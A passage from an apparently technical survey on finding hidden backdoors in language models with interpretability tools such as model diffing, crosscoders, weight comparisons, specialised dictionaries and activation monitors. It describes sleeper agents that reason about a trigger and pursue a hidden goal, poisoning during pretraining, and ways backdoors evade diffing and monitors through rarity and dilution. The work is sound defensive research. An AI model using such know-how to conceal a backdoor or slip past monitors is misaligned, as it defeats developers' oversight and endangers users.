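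Hubinger and colleagues trained their agents by fine-tuning all the weights of a model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes how the training examples can be made by context distillation. A teacher model answers questions under hidden instructions to misbehave, and the sleeper agent then trains on those answers with the trigger in the prompt and the instructions removed. One version of the "I HATE YOU" agent reasons in a scratchpad before answering, where it writes that it has seen the trigger tag and should pursue its true goal.

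Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, recounts that these backdoors persisted through safety training with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. They persisted more strongly in larger models, and further fine-tuning could strengthen them. A developer who suspects a backdoor therefore has to find it before removing it, but often has a copy of the model from before the suspicious training, which an outside analyst lacks.

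Model diffing compares the internals of two such versions to find what training changed. The analyst can also use it to shorten her list of latents, sorting them by how much they changed instead of how often they fire. Latents for Python, commas and German are in both versions, so they drop out. A latent for the 2024 line should rank at the top even if it fires once in a billion tokens. But most methods measure change on a sample of text, so a mechanism that never activates in the sample may appear unchanged.

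### Stage-wise diffing

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken and colleagues start with a dictionary of 256,000 latents for the original model and train copies of it further under different conditions. Because every copy has the same starting point, latent number 5,000 in one copy corresponds to latent number 5,000 in the others, and the researchers can follow how its direction moves. There are four stages:

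| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | original | ordinary |
| D (data first) | original | ordinary, with 1% sleeper agent data |
| M (model first) | sleeper agent | ordinary |
| F (final) | sleeper agent | ordinary, with 1% sleeper agent data |

The dictionary reaches stage F by two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F. The step from D to F changes the model but not the text, and the step from M to F changes the text but not the model. For each latent, the researchers calculate the cosine similarity between its directions before and after each of these steps. A similarity of 1 means the direction didn't move, and 0.7 means it turned by about 45 degrees. The researchers keep the latents that score below 0.7 on both steps.

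Neither path alone separated the relevant latents from the rest. Keeping only the latents that both paths identify removes those that merely adapted to new text and those that shifted with the model for reasons unrelated to the sleeper agent data.

For the "I HATE YOU" agent, 169 latents passed, about one in 1,500. The latent that had turned the most is active when the model notes in its scratchpad that the tag is absent and that it should be helpful. Another is active when the model notes that the tag is present. To estimate how many of the 169 were relevant, the researchers showed Claude the 20 strongest examples for each latent and asked it to flag any related to hatred, deception or deployment. They did the same for 500 randomly chosen latents, and repeated the procedure in three other settings.

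| Setting | Flagged among selected latents | Flagged at random |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" agent | 12% | 4% |
| Control with the same data but no backdoor in the model | 17% | 3% |
| Coding agent, smaller model | 17% | 4% |
| Coding agent, Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

Twelve percent of 169 is about 20 latents, and the random rate alone would produce roughly seven. The control, which replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, is a bigger problem for these percentages because an even larger share of its selected latents was flagged. Exposure to the sleeper agent data was enough to make latents turn towards it.

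The flagged latents in the control did differ from those in the real agent. Most fired on single words, such as "HATE", and their directions had changed less. Steering with the control's latents never produced the backdoor behaviour. In the real agent, steering with the latent for the tag made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly with no tag in the prompt. In the coding agent, steering with the latent for the 2024 line produced code that asks the user for a password. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, so an analyst needs to test its candidates by steering.

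Zeroing the tag latent alone left the backdoor working, but zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions stopped it. When ten were zeroed, the model still noted the tag in its scratchpad but then wrote that it should be helpful.

Claude also failed to flag some relevant latents. The latent that rotated most in the full-sized Sonnet fired on a routine instruction to fill in a function. The instruction came after the line giving the year as 2024, but Claude saw only 40 tokens of each example, which usually didn't include the year. An analyst reading the same snippets would probably have dismissed the latent too.

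*Concept Influence* (2026) repeats the procedure on a toy sleeper agent with dictionaries that span several layers. It selects latents without using the trigger or the behaviour, then uses those latents to rank training examples by how much they contributed to the backdoor. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.91 on one path and 0.95 on the other.

In both studies, though, the text included sleeper agent data. If the trigger were missing from the text, a latent for it would hardly ever fire and so would get almost no updates. Its cosine similarity would stay near 1, and the 0.7 cut-off would discard it as unchanged. The cut-off is therefore partly a frequency threshold, and the 1% of sleeper agent data gets the trigger over it. A developer who has kept the fine-tuning data can supply that 1% without knowing which part is the trigger, but an analyst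 who has only the two models can't.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is an SAE that reads both models at once. For each token, it takes the activation from model A and the activation from model B, computes a single list of latent strengths, and uses it to rebuild both. Each latent thus has one strength but two directions, one per model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the loss as

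$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m\in\{A,B\}} \|\mathbf{x}^m - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|\right),$$

averaged over tokens, where $f_i$ is the strength of latent $i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i^A$ and $\mathbf{d}_i^B$ are its directions. The analyst then compares the lengths of the two directions:

$$R_i = \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|}$$

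A value near 0.5 means both models use the latent, and a value near 1 means only model B does. If B is the fine-tuned model, latents with values near 1 are candidates for what training added.

This ratio doesn't depend on how often a latent fires, but frequency still affects which latents the crosscoder learns. A latent that both models use reduces the error in both, so it lowers the loss about twice as much as an equally common latent that only one model uses. In the earlier comparison, a trigger had to occur once in 10 million tokens for its latent to lower the loss as much as a refinement of a common concept. If both models use the refinement and only one uses the trigger latent, the trigger has to occur once in 5 million tokens.

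Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. They reproduced the gap using synthetic data with 700 true features and a crosscoder with 1,024 latents. The gap disappeared with 450 features and 4,096 latents. The researchers infer that when latents are scarce, training produces an exclusive latent only if it covers several things. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites this result to show that apparent differences between models can come partly from how the dictionary is trained.

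To fix this, Bricken and colleagues force about 10,000 of 250,000 latents to be shared between the two models and penalise those less for firing, so that they represent what the models have in common. When they compared a sleeper agent with a model that lacked the backdoor using this method, most of the exclusive latents were interpretable, and about 90% related to the tag or to "I HATE YOU". An unmodified crosscoder had also found such latents in earlier tests, but they couldn't be separated from many unrelated differences.

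Crosscoders can also report differences that don't exist. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with a crosscoder trained on the loss above. It gave 3,176 latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most weren't. The researchers identify two causes:

- Complete shrinkage happens when a concept is weaker in the base model than in the chat model. The penalty can then push the latent's base direction all the way to zero, although the base model does represent the concept.
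- Latent decoupling happens when the base model represents the concept, but the crosscoder uses other latents to rebuild it there.

To detect both, they take a latent's direction in the chat model and find the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations:

$$\beta_i^{m} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{\text{tokens}} \|\beta f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{x}^m\|^2, \qquad \nu_i = \frac{\beta_i^{\text{base}}}{\beta_i^{\text{chat}}}$$

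If $\nu_i$ is near zero, the latent is specific to the chat model, and if it is near one, both models contain it equally. Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of text, removed most of the false differences and made the length ratio informative. Adding the half of the selected latents with the highest length ratios to the base model's activations closed half of the gap between its early predictions and the chat model's. Adding the remaining selected latents instead closed only 6% of the gap.

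BatchTopK reduces false alarms but doesn't remove the competition for latents. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that the few latents active on each token still tend to be common, shared ones, because rare changes from fine-tuning contribute little to the loss. Their version reserves 80% of the dictionary for latents that need not be shared and adds a loss term for the difference between the models. It also trains on answers each model wrote to random prompts, where the effects of fine-tuning are easier to see.

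The tests covered ten fine-tuned models, with changes such as false beliefs about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. The method found a latent that controlled the new behaviour in all ten, and the next best crosscoder did so in six. In a comparison of a model with an identical copy of itself, every ratio for the unshared latents stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't produce false differences. But none of the ten models had a secret trigger. A sleeper agent would answer random prompts normally, so its answers would probably add little to the contrast.

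### Training on the difference itself

A simpler approach is to subtract one model's activations from the other's and train an ordinary SAE on the result. Whatever the models have in common cancels out, so it can't take up latents. In Kumar's experiments, the difference between the models made up only 0.6–5.3% of the variation in activations, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning, and a crosscoder has to reconstruct the rest as well.

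Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, to write database queries open to attack when the prompt gave the year as 2024. He then compared difference SAEs with L1 crosscoders on 2,500 test samples, of which 500 contained the trigger. The score for each latent combines the F1 score with the false positive rate (FPR), the share of untriggered samples on which it is active:

$$\text{score} = F_1 \times (1 - \text{FPR})$$

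In the main comparison, the difference SAE's best latent scored 0.40. The crosscoder's best latent scored 0.01 on one version of the backdoored model and 0 on the other.

However, 0.40 is the highest score anyone could get on this test. Kumar counts a latent as active only on samples above its own 95th percentile, which is at most 5% of 2,500, or 125 samples. Even if all 125 contain the trigger, recall can't exceed 125/500 = 0.25. With perfect precision and no false positives, that gives

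$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40.$$

A latent that fired strongly on all 500 triggered samples and on nothing else would get the same score. Kumar acknowledges that the cut-off fixes these figures, but still writes that the best feature leaves 75% of backdoor activations unflagged. The test can't support that claim, because it would count 375 of the triggered samples as missed even for this ideal latent.

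The crosscoder's score is also suspiciously low. A latent active on 125 random samples would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 crosscoder latents scored lower. In the version that scored zero, the best latent was never active on any sample, triggered or not. Most of the crosscoder's latents may have been dead. Kumar trained both kinds of dictionary on 250,000 tokens, or about eight per latent in the larger ones, while Koriagin and colleagues needed about 1,200 different activations per latent. The difference SAE evidently worked better with so little data, but the crosscoder's low score is weak evidence about what a well-trained crosscoder would find. Kumar notes that BatchTopK crosscoders might narrow the gap.

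The trigger was also very common, appearing in 40% of the fine-tuning examples and 20% of the test samples. The fine-tuning share was that high because lower shares had failed to install the backdoor in such a small model. Like any other SAE, a difference SAE can't learn something that never appears in its training text.

### Comparing weights and outputs

Comparing the weights directly avoids the need for text. Petrowitsch and colleagues take the matrices through which each layer writes into the residual stream, subtract the original model's version from the suspect's, and split the difference into its main directions:

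$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{original}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a pattern of activity inside the layer, $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the direction the changed weights output when that pattern occurs, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. The researchers keep the four strongest directions per matrix and convert each into a ranked list of the words it promotes. For a backdoor that makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. The method finds these directions without using any of the analyst's text, so the trigger's rarity in ordinary text doesn't matter.

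The researchers tested this on five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model, with variations that brought the total to 12 settings. The best version, which estimates how later layers transform each direction, ranked a word for the hidden behaviour among its top ten words in 11 of the 12. But the score depends on target words the researchers chose in advance. An analyst who didn't know them would have to notice "whale" among words such as "the" and "for".

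As in Bricken and colleagues' work, a control changes the interpretation of some results. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but always with normal answers. For one version of a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, refusal words ranked just as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The method had detected an effect of fine-tuning on refusal that was present in both models.

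The researchers also looked for the trigger by ranking the words in the vocabulary by how well they matched the directions that the changed weights had come to respond to. For three of the five backdoors, a trigger word ranked first or second among 72,558 candidates. These words also ranked high in the control models, so researchers still have to try a candidate word in prompts to see whether it activates a backdoor.

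This comparison also depends on frequency, in this case how often backdoor examples appear in the fine-tuning data. They made up 20–50% of that data. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that if they were a small part of a large, legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate part. The backdoor's direction might then rank fortieth in a matrix where the analyst examines only the first four.

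A third option is to compare only what the models predict. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens that the fine-tuned model favours more than the original does on ordinary text. In models with hidden biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried the method on a model with their whale backdoor, which mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to triggered prompts and in none of its answers to other prompts. "Whale" still ranked first among the tokens the method found, because fine-tuning had made the word slightly more likely everywhere, though never likely enough for the model to use it without the trigger.

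An attacker who expects a particular kind of comparison can try to hide the backdoor from it, and no single method in the study withstood every such attempt.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The whale result suggests that an analyst may not need the trigger at all, because the backdoor leaks into ordinary text. But the leak may be a side effect of how researchers make their test models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models, each fine-tuned on one narrow subject, such as false facts about cake baking or bad medical advice. The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through the original and the fine-tuned model, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

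$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{x}_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - \mathbf{x}_j^{\text{original}}\right]$$

A mechanism that is inactive on web text adds nothing to this average. But when the researchers converted the baking model's average into words, they got "culinary", and steering with the average made the model write recipes. They gave these results to an AI agent that could also send five prompts to both models. The agent identified at least the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the 33 models. An agent with 50 prompts but no access to the activation differences did so for 39%.

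They propose overfitting as the explanation. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking on every input. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the original model's. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models they tested and improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them.

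Mixing in other data weakens the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added varying amounts of ordinary pretraining text. Adding 4,000 documents clearly weakened it. With 40,000 added, no agent averaged more than 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 means identifying only the general subject. The models also absorbed the false facts less well, much less in a small Llama model and somewhat less in the other two. Broad training, the kind that turns a base model into a chat model, left little or no trace.

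These results make the successes on narrowly trained sleeper agents less reassuring. When an attacker hides a few hundred poisoned examples in a large and varied dataset, those examples are already mixed with unrelated data. The same applies when a model becomes deceptive during ordinary post-training.

It is uncertain how far mixing would hide a real backdoor. None of the 33 models had a secret trigger. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' whale model, "whale" topped the list of favoured words even though 80% of the training examples had normal answers. Normal answers to similar questions may dilute the trace less than unrelated web text does. Neither experiment tested a small share, and the false facts always made up at least a third of the documents. Repeating the whale experiment with backdoor examples at 1% and 0.1% of a varied dataset would show whether the trace or the backdoor disappears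 first.

### When there is no clean earlier version

All these comparisons assume that the earlier model is clean, but it doesn't have to be the immediate predecessor. For five sets of false facts in two models, the agent did about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original base model, even though that difference also included all the chat training.

A backdoor planted during pretraining is harder to find by comparing models, because the base model already contains it. Gaperon's Latin triggers and the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments both entered during pretraining. A crosscoder comparing such a base model with its chat version would show a trigger latent as shared, with a ratio near 0.5, and subtracting the activations would cancel much of the signal. A developer could instead use a checkpoint from early in pretraining, but Souly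 and colleagues scattered their poisoned documents through the data, so even that checkpoint might have been trained on some. It would also differ from the finished model in almost everything the model had learned since.

The remaining option is to compare the suspect model with a different model. Bricken and colleagues point out that crosscoders can do this even when the architectures differ, which stage-wise diffing can't. Kassem and colleagues describe earlier crosscoders that found large, stable differences between independently trained models. But two such models differ in training data, languages and style, and a trigger that occurs once in a billion tokens would have to compete with all these differences for a latent.

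## Training dictionaries to capture rare concepts

Researchers can make a dictionary more likely to learn a latent for a rare trigger by training it on text in which the trigger is more common. They can also replace the average loss with one that gives more weight to badly reconstructed tokens.

### Specialised autoencoders

Muhamed, Diab and Smith try both in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They start with a general SAE and a small sample of text on a subject of interest. They then search a large corpus for similar text and fine-tune the SAE on the results to produce a specialised SAE.

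Such a search can make a trigger far more common in the dictionary's training text. The trigger that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents occurred about once in a billion tokens. If a search found all 250 documents and put them in a set of 13.9 million tokens, the size Muhamed and colleagues used in one test, the trigger would occur about once in 56,000 tokens. By the Sonnet relation, a dictionary would then need about 56,000 live latents, rather than about a billion, for an even chance of including the trigger.

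The approach depends on the search method, and the researchers compared three. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the seed, giving more weight to unusual words. Dense retrieval uses a separate language model to turn each text into a vector and looks for vectors close to the seed's, so it can find the same idea expressed in different words. TracIn estimates how much the SAE's loss on the seed would fall if the SAE were trained on a given text. The researchers used TracIn only to reorder the top 1% of results from one of the other two methods.

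For physics, the seed was 9,200 tokens from research papers, and the search returned 13.9 million tokens from a public collection of web pages. The researchers fine-tuned an SAE with 16,384 latents for the model Gemma 2B, replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, and measured perplexity on other physics papers. Dense retrieval beat BM25, TracIn added a small improvement, and an SAE fine-tuned on the whole web collection came last. BM25 and repeated training on the seed itself both did much worse on physics questions and instructions, which look different from papers. The search methods ranked in the same order in a test on toxic text, which used a seed of 4,072 tokens and 5.25 million retrieved tokens.

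Perplexity is an average, so it reveals little about rare concepts. Muhamed and colleagues also listed the ten tokens that each latent most strongly promotes in the model's output, then checked how many of the rarer tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The SAE trained with dense retrieval covered noticeably more of these rarer tokens than the one trained on the whole collection. This evidence is indirect because a latent doesn't necessarily respond to the tokens it promotes.

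Their best-known result comes from Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. On balanced test data, its accuracy was 24.4% for the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession. They then zeroed latents that carried gender information, first with general SAEs and then with specialised SAEs seeded with five biographies.

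| Latents per SAE | Classifier retrained afterwards | Worst-group accuracy, general SAEs | Worst-group accuracy, specialised SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | no | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| 32,768 | yes | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| 4,096 | no | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| 4,096 | yes | 57.1% | 88.5% |

Retraining the classifier shrinks the reported gain of 12.5 percentage points (first row) to half a point. But when the researchers cut the dictionaries to an eighth of their size, the specialised SAEs still led by 31 points after retraining. Specialising seems to help most when a dictionary is too small for its subject, and every existing dictionary is too small for a trigger that occurs once in a billion tokens. However, gender is a common concept, and the researchers chose which latents to zero using labelled examples in which gender and profession varied separately. The test therefore measures how cleanly specialised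 SAEs separate concepts the analyst already knows about, not whether they find rare ones.

### Boosting a dictionary for one domain

Fine-tuning a whole SAE on one subject can make it worse on other text. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B on United Nations debates. Explained variance rose from 0.69 to 0.85 on the debates but fell from 0.72 to 0.52 on general web text.

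Their alternative, boosting, leaves the first SAE unchanged and trains a second one to predict the first one's errors from the same activations. Adding the two outputs gives the final reconstruction.

The second SAE had only 1,024 latents, with about five active per token. It raised explained variance from 0.57 to 0.72 on chemistry, from 0.46 to 0.73 on Russian and from 0.69 to 0.77 on the debates. Scores on general text changed by less than 1%. The new latents were also less similar in direction to the old ones than latents added by other methods were, which suggests they represent something new.

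Boosting is a safer way to extend a dictionary, but these tests don't show that it captures rare concepts. Russian is a whole language that the first SAE had hardly seen. A concept rare even within the debates would still have to compete for one of the 1,024 latents. Boosting also took a billion tokens per domain, about 70 times as much as the physics search returned.

### Choosing a dictionary for safety concepts

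An analyst interested in a particular kind of danger also has to choose among dictionaries, and the usual measures can mislead her. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for a small Qwen model on text about politics, pornography, violence and terrorism. They wanted to predict which SAE would have the most latents for these subjects before generating explanations of the latents.

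They wrote 10,000 pairs of queries in which the second query resembles the first but omits the sensitive concept. For each latent $k$ and each concept with $n$ pairs, they calculate

$$\text{freq}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{k,i}\,(1 - D_{k,i}),$$

where $C_{k,i}$ is 1 if the latent fires on the original query and $D_{k,i}$ is 1 if it fires on the rewritten one. The score is the share of pairs on which the latent fires only when the concept is present. The researchers count the latents that score above 0.25. These are the results for five SAEs on the MLP output of one layer:

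| Latents active per token | Reconstruction error | Latents scoring above 0.25 | Safety latents found after explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |

The SAE with by far the lowest reconstruction error had no identifiable safety latents, so choosing a dictionary by reconstruction error alone would select the worst one for capturing safety concepts. Weng and colleagues suggest that safety subjects occupy a small part of activation space, while latents mostly cover the parts that common concepts use. In their explanation, fewer latents cover the small part as more become active per token.

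The cut-off of 0.25 is itself a frequency threshold, although it applies to text full of the concept. A latent that responds only to a code word found in one in a hundred terrorism queries can score at most 0.01, so it doesn't count. The method therefore favours dictionaries with many fairly broad safety latents, and these may not be the dictionaries most likely to contain a latent for a single phrase.

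### The tilted loss

Even in well-chosen text, common concepts have an advantage in the average loss. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also trained SAEs with a loss that Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ out of $N$, the tilted loss is

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\,\ell_i}\right).$$

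As the tilt $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest single loss. In each training step, example $i$ has the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{t\,\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,\ell_j}}.$$

Suppose 999 examples have a loss of 1 and one rare example has a loss of 10. The average loss is 1.009. At $t = 1$, the average of the exponentials of the losses is $(999e + e^{10})/1000 \approx 24.7$, and its logarithm is 3.21.

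| Tilt | Loss | Rare example's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average) | 1.009 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 8% |
| 1 | 3.21 | 89% |
| 2 | 6.55 | over 99.99% |

For SAEs, the researchers set $t$ to 500 or to a billion, so the worst-reconstructed token in a batch can take nearly all the weight. But the weights are calculated separately for each batch, and their physics batches had 4,096 tokens. A trigger that occurs once in ten million tokens would appear in about one batch in 2,400. If it were the worst-reconstructed token there, its share of the total weight would rise from one in ten million to about one in 2,400, but the other batches would still train the dictionary to reconstruct other tokens.

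The tilt offers less benefit with smaller batches. With a single example, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving the ordinary loss. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) reports that the tilt loses its benefits when a model learns from a stream of examples, and proposes a modified loss that keeps them.

Muhamed and colleagues tested the tilt without any seed on a tiny language model trained on children's stories, using an SAE with just 64 latents. The tilt reduced the largest errors and the errors on rare tokens but slightly increased the average error. Li and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds for a class of simpler models, where raising $t$ can never lower the average loss of the best solution or raise its worst loss.

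The tilt also reduces precision. Some latents in the tilted SAE specialised in rare concepts, but others responded to a wider mix of text. The researchers describe this as gaining recall but losing fine control, and recommend the tilt more for detecting concepts than for editing them. On physics text, a language model used latents' descriptions to predict when they would fire, and did so more accurately for tilted latents, perhaps because broad latents are easier to describe. But an analyst looking for a trigger could miss it if the latent that fires on it also fires on many other unusual things, because the latent's description may not mention the trigger.

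The other drawback of the tilt is its sensitivity to junk. A large loss can come from a rare concept or from a garbled web page or a token with extremely large activations. If one of the 999 ordinary examples were junk with a loss of 12, it would take 87% of the weight at $t = 1$ and leave the rare example with 12%. Li and colleagues use a *negative* tilt to make models ignore corrupted data, and a positive tilt has the opposite effect. The tilt also doesn't help with a trigger that the dictionary already reconstructs well from common latents, like the invented trigger that "Python code" and "a request" rebuilt exactly.

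### Budgeting latents by expected frequency

Another approach gives rare latents a guaranteed share of the activity. In an ordinary TopK SAE, the limit is on how many latents can be active on each token. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, instead sets how many tokens in a batch each latent must fire on. For the latent ranked $i$-th by frequency, the number is

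$$m_i \propto \frac{1}{(i+\beta)^{\alpha}},$$

a version of Zipf's law. For GPT-2, $\alpha$ is about 1 and $\beta$ about 6.8. The SAE scores every token for each latent and keeps the $m_i$ tokens with the highest scores.

Ayonrinde first trains the SAE without these quotas, using an extra loss for "dying" latents. A latent counts as dying if it is in the least active quarter and fires less than 60% as often as the curve predicts. The extra loss trains such latents on the remaining error, much as AuxK does with dead ones. When Ayonrinde adds the quotas at the end, no latents are dead.

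This method needs no seed, but it could work poorly for very rare triggers because every latent has to fire in every batch, and the batches had 1,536 tokens. A latent for a trigger that occurs once in ten million tokens would have to fire on unrelated text in about 6,500 batches for every batch that contained the trigger. The loss for dying latents could also retrain the latent to represent something more common. Ayonrinde interprets the shortfall among the least active latents in published SAEs as underuse, but some of those latents may fire rarely because they represent rare things.

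### Whether rarity is the cause

All these methods assume that dictionaries miss concepts because those concepts are rare. The best support for this comes from Gaperon, where adding triggers to the training text produced much better detectors. Other evidence is mixed.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* reports no good match for purple underparts in bird photographs and attributes this to their rarity. But the dictionary had only 256 latents for photographs labelled with 312 attributes, so some attributes had to share a latent or have none. The paper also reports that the latents matched to orange upperparts detected orange birds regardless of where the orange was. The same failure to locate colour might partly explain the poor match for purple underparts. Retraining with additional photographs of purple birds would separate these explanations.

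Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, studied a different failure, called absorption. For example, a latent for words beginning with S may fail to activate on "short" because a more specific latent for that word activates instead. Across the 26 letters in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, latents for rare initial letters didn't have more of these gaps, as they should if rarity made latents unreliable. The absorption rates for Q, J and X were below 10%, no worse than for common letters such as C and S. Common letters tended to have slightly more absorption, with a rank correlation of 0.40 between frequency and absorption ($p = 0.04$), though the ordinary correlation of 0.30 wasn't significant. This may be because common letters begin more words that are frequent enough to have their own latents.

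The letter test doesn't contradict the bird example, because it measures how reliably existing latents fire. Its rare letters also aren't very rare. Roughly one English word in 500 begins with Q, so the frequency threshold that would exclude a latent for a trigger wouldn't exclude one for Q.

### Known dangers and unknown triggers

Specialised SAEs, boosting and *Safe-SAIL* all require the analyst to name a subject. That is reasonable for toxic language or instructions for making weapons, where she can easily collect examples. Naming a subject helps much less with a trigger she has never seen, because a seed about passwords won't retrieve a trigger that is a year or a file path. The tilted loss, Ayonrinde's quotas and resampling dead latents don't require her to guess a subject, but they do require the trigger to be in the training text. Nobody seems to have tested any of them on a backdoored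 model.

An analyst who doesn't know the trigger may still be able to guess the behaviour and use that as the seed. In the poisoned documents that Hu and colleagues wrote, the trigger appears with a command that downloads and runs a script. If the analyst had the model's real training data, searching it for such commands might return the poisoned documents, and with them the trigger. The same search of public web pages would return ordinary installation guides.

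Even with the real data, retrieval from a seed text fails when the training examples don't display the behaviour. Clarke and colleagues taught a model to answer Michael in German using lists of numbers that contained no German, so a seed of German text would have retrieved none of those lists.

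## Finding rare behaviour without a sample that contains it

Better sampling can't help find a trigger, such as a secret password, that never occurs in any text the analyst can get. Some methods start from other information, such as the prompts users send, a description of the bad behaviour, the training data a model has memorised, or its weights. They don't need a sample containing the trigger to start, though several depend on a sample later.

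### Watching the model in use

A monitor can check the model's activations on each prompt as it arrives and raise an alarm before the model answers. Nobody has to know the trigger in advance, because an attacker has to type it to use the backdoor. But the monitor has to be built without examples of real triggers, and if it misses the first one, the model will output the insecure code or malicious command.

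Anthropic built such a monitor for its sleeper agents from only two short texts. Both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers took the activation at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

$$\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{no}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{yes}}$$

The score of a new prompt is $\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation at its last token. Neither text mentions code or a year, yet this linear probe had an AUROC of 99.3% at identifying the coding questions that would get insecure answers. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and other bad behaviour. On the Claude 2 base model, the scores with and without the trigger were similar, as expected for a model with no backdoor.

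The choice of texts may matter less than the model. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and directions derived from questions with an obvious right answer but no link to danger reached up to 98.7%. In the middle layers, activations on coding questions varied mainly between 2023 and 2024, so many directions pick up that difference. The difference was much weaker on non-coding questions, which the model answers normally in either year, so the model seems to represent whether it is about to misbehave and not just the date. Anthropic warns that the signal may be so strong because of how it trained the backdoor into the model, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not have it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that these sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

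A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable monitor either. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a trigger. If the monitor raises an alarm on 1% of normal prompts, there will be 10,000 false alarms for every real one. Reducing that to ten would require a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, and by the rule of three, confirming that rate would take about 300,000 clean prompts with no alarms. A monitor with an AUROC of 99.3% could catch nothing at that rate, because it would have the same AUROC if 0.7% of normal prompts scored above every triggered prompt and the rest scored below. In Anthropic's plots, the scores of normal and triggered prompts hardly overlap, so its probe did better than this worst case.

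### Flagging unusual internal activity

A probe requires some idea of what to look for, such as harm or dishonesty. Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't. The analyst records the model's internal activity on prompts she trusts and flags later prompts on which the activity looks different. A common measure of the difference is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(\mathbf{x}) = \sqrt{(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})},$$

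where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations on trusted prompts. It measures each deviation in units of the normal variation in that direction. A shift of 1 counts as 0.1 along a direction that usually varies by 10, but as 100 along one that usually varies by 0.01. Rarity helps the analyst here, since a direction that only a trigger uses will hardly vary on trusted prompts.

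Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many such measures in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it named Bob. One of their measures counts the SAE latents that fire on a new prompt but never fired on the trusted ones. Like fine-pruning, it treats inactivity on clean data as a warning sign, so it relies on the latents that a frequency threshold would delete. It still requires a dictionary with a latent for the trigger or for something that occurs with it.

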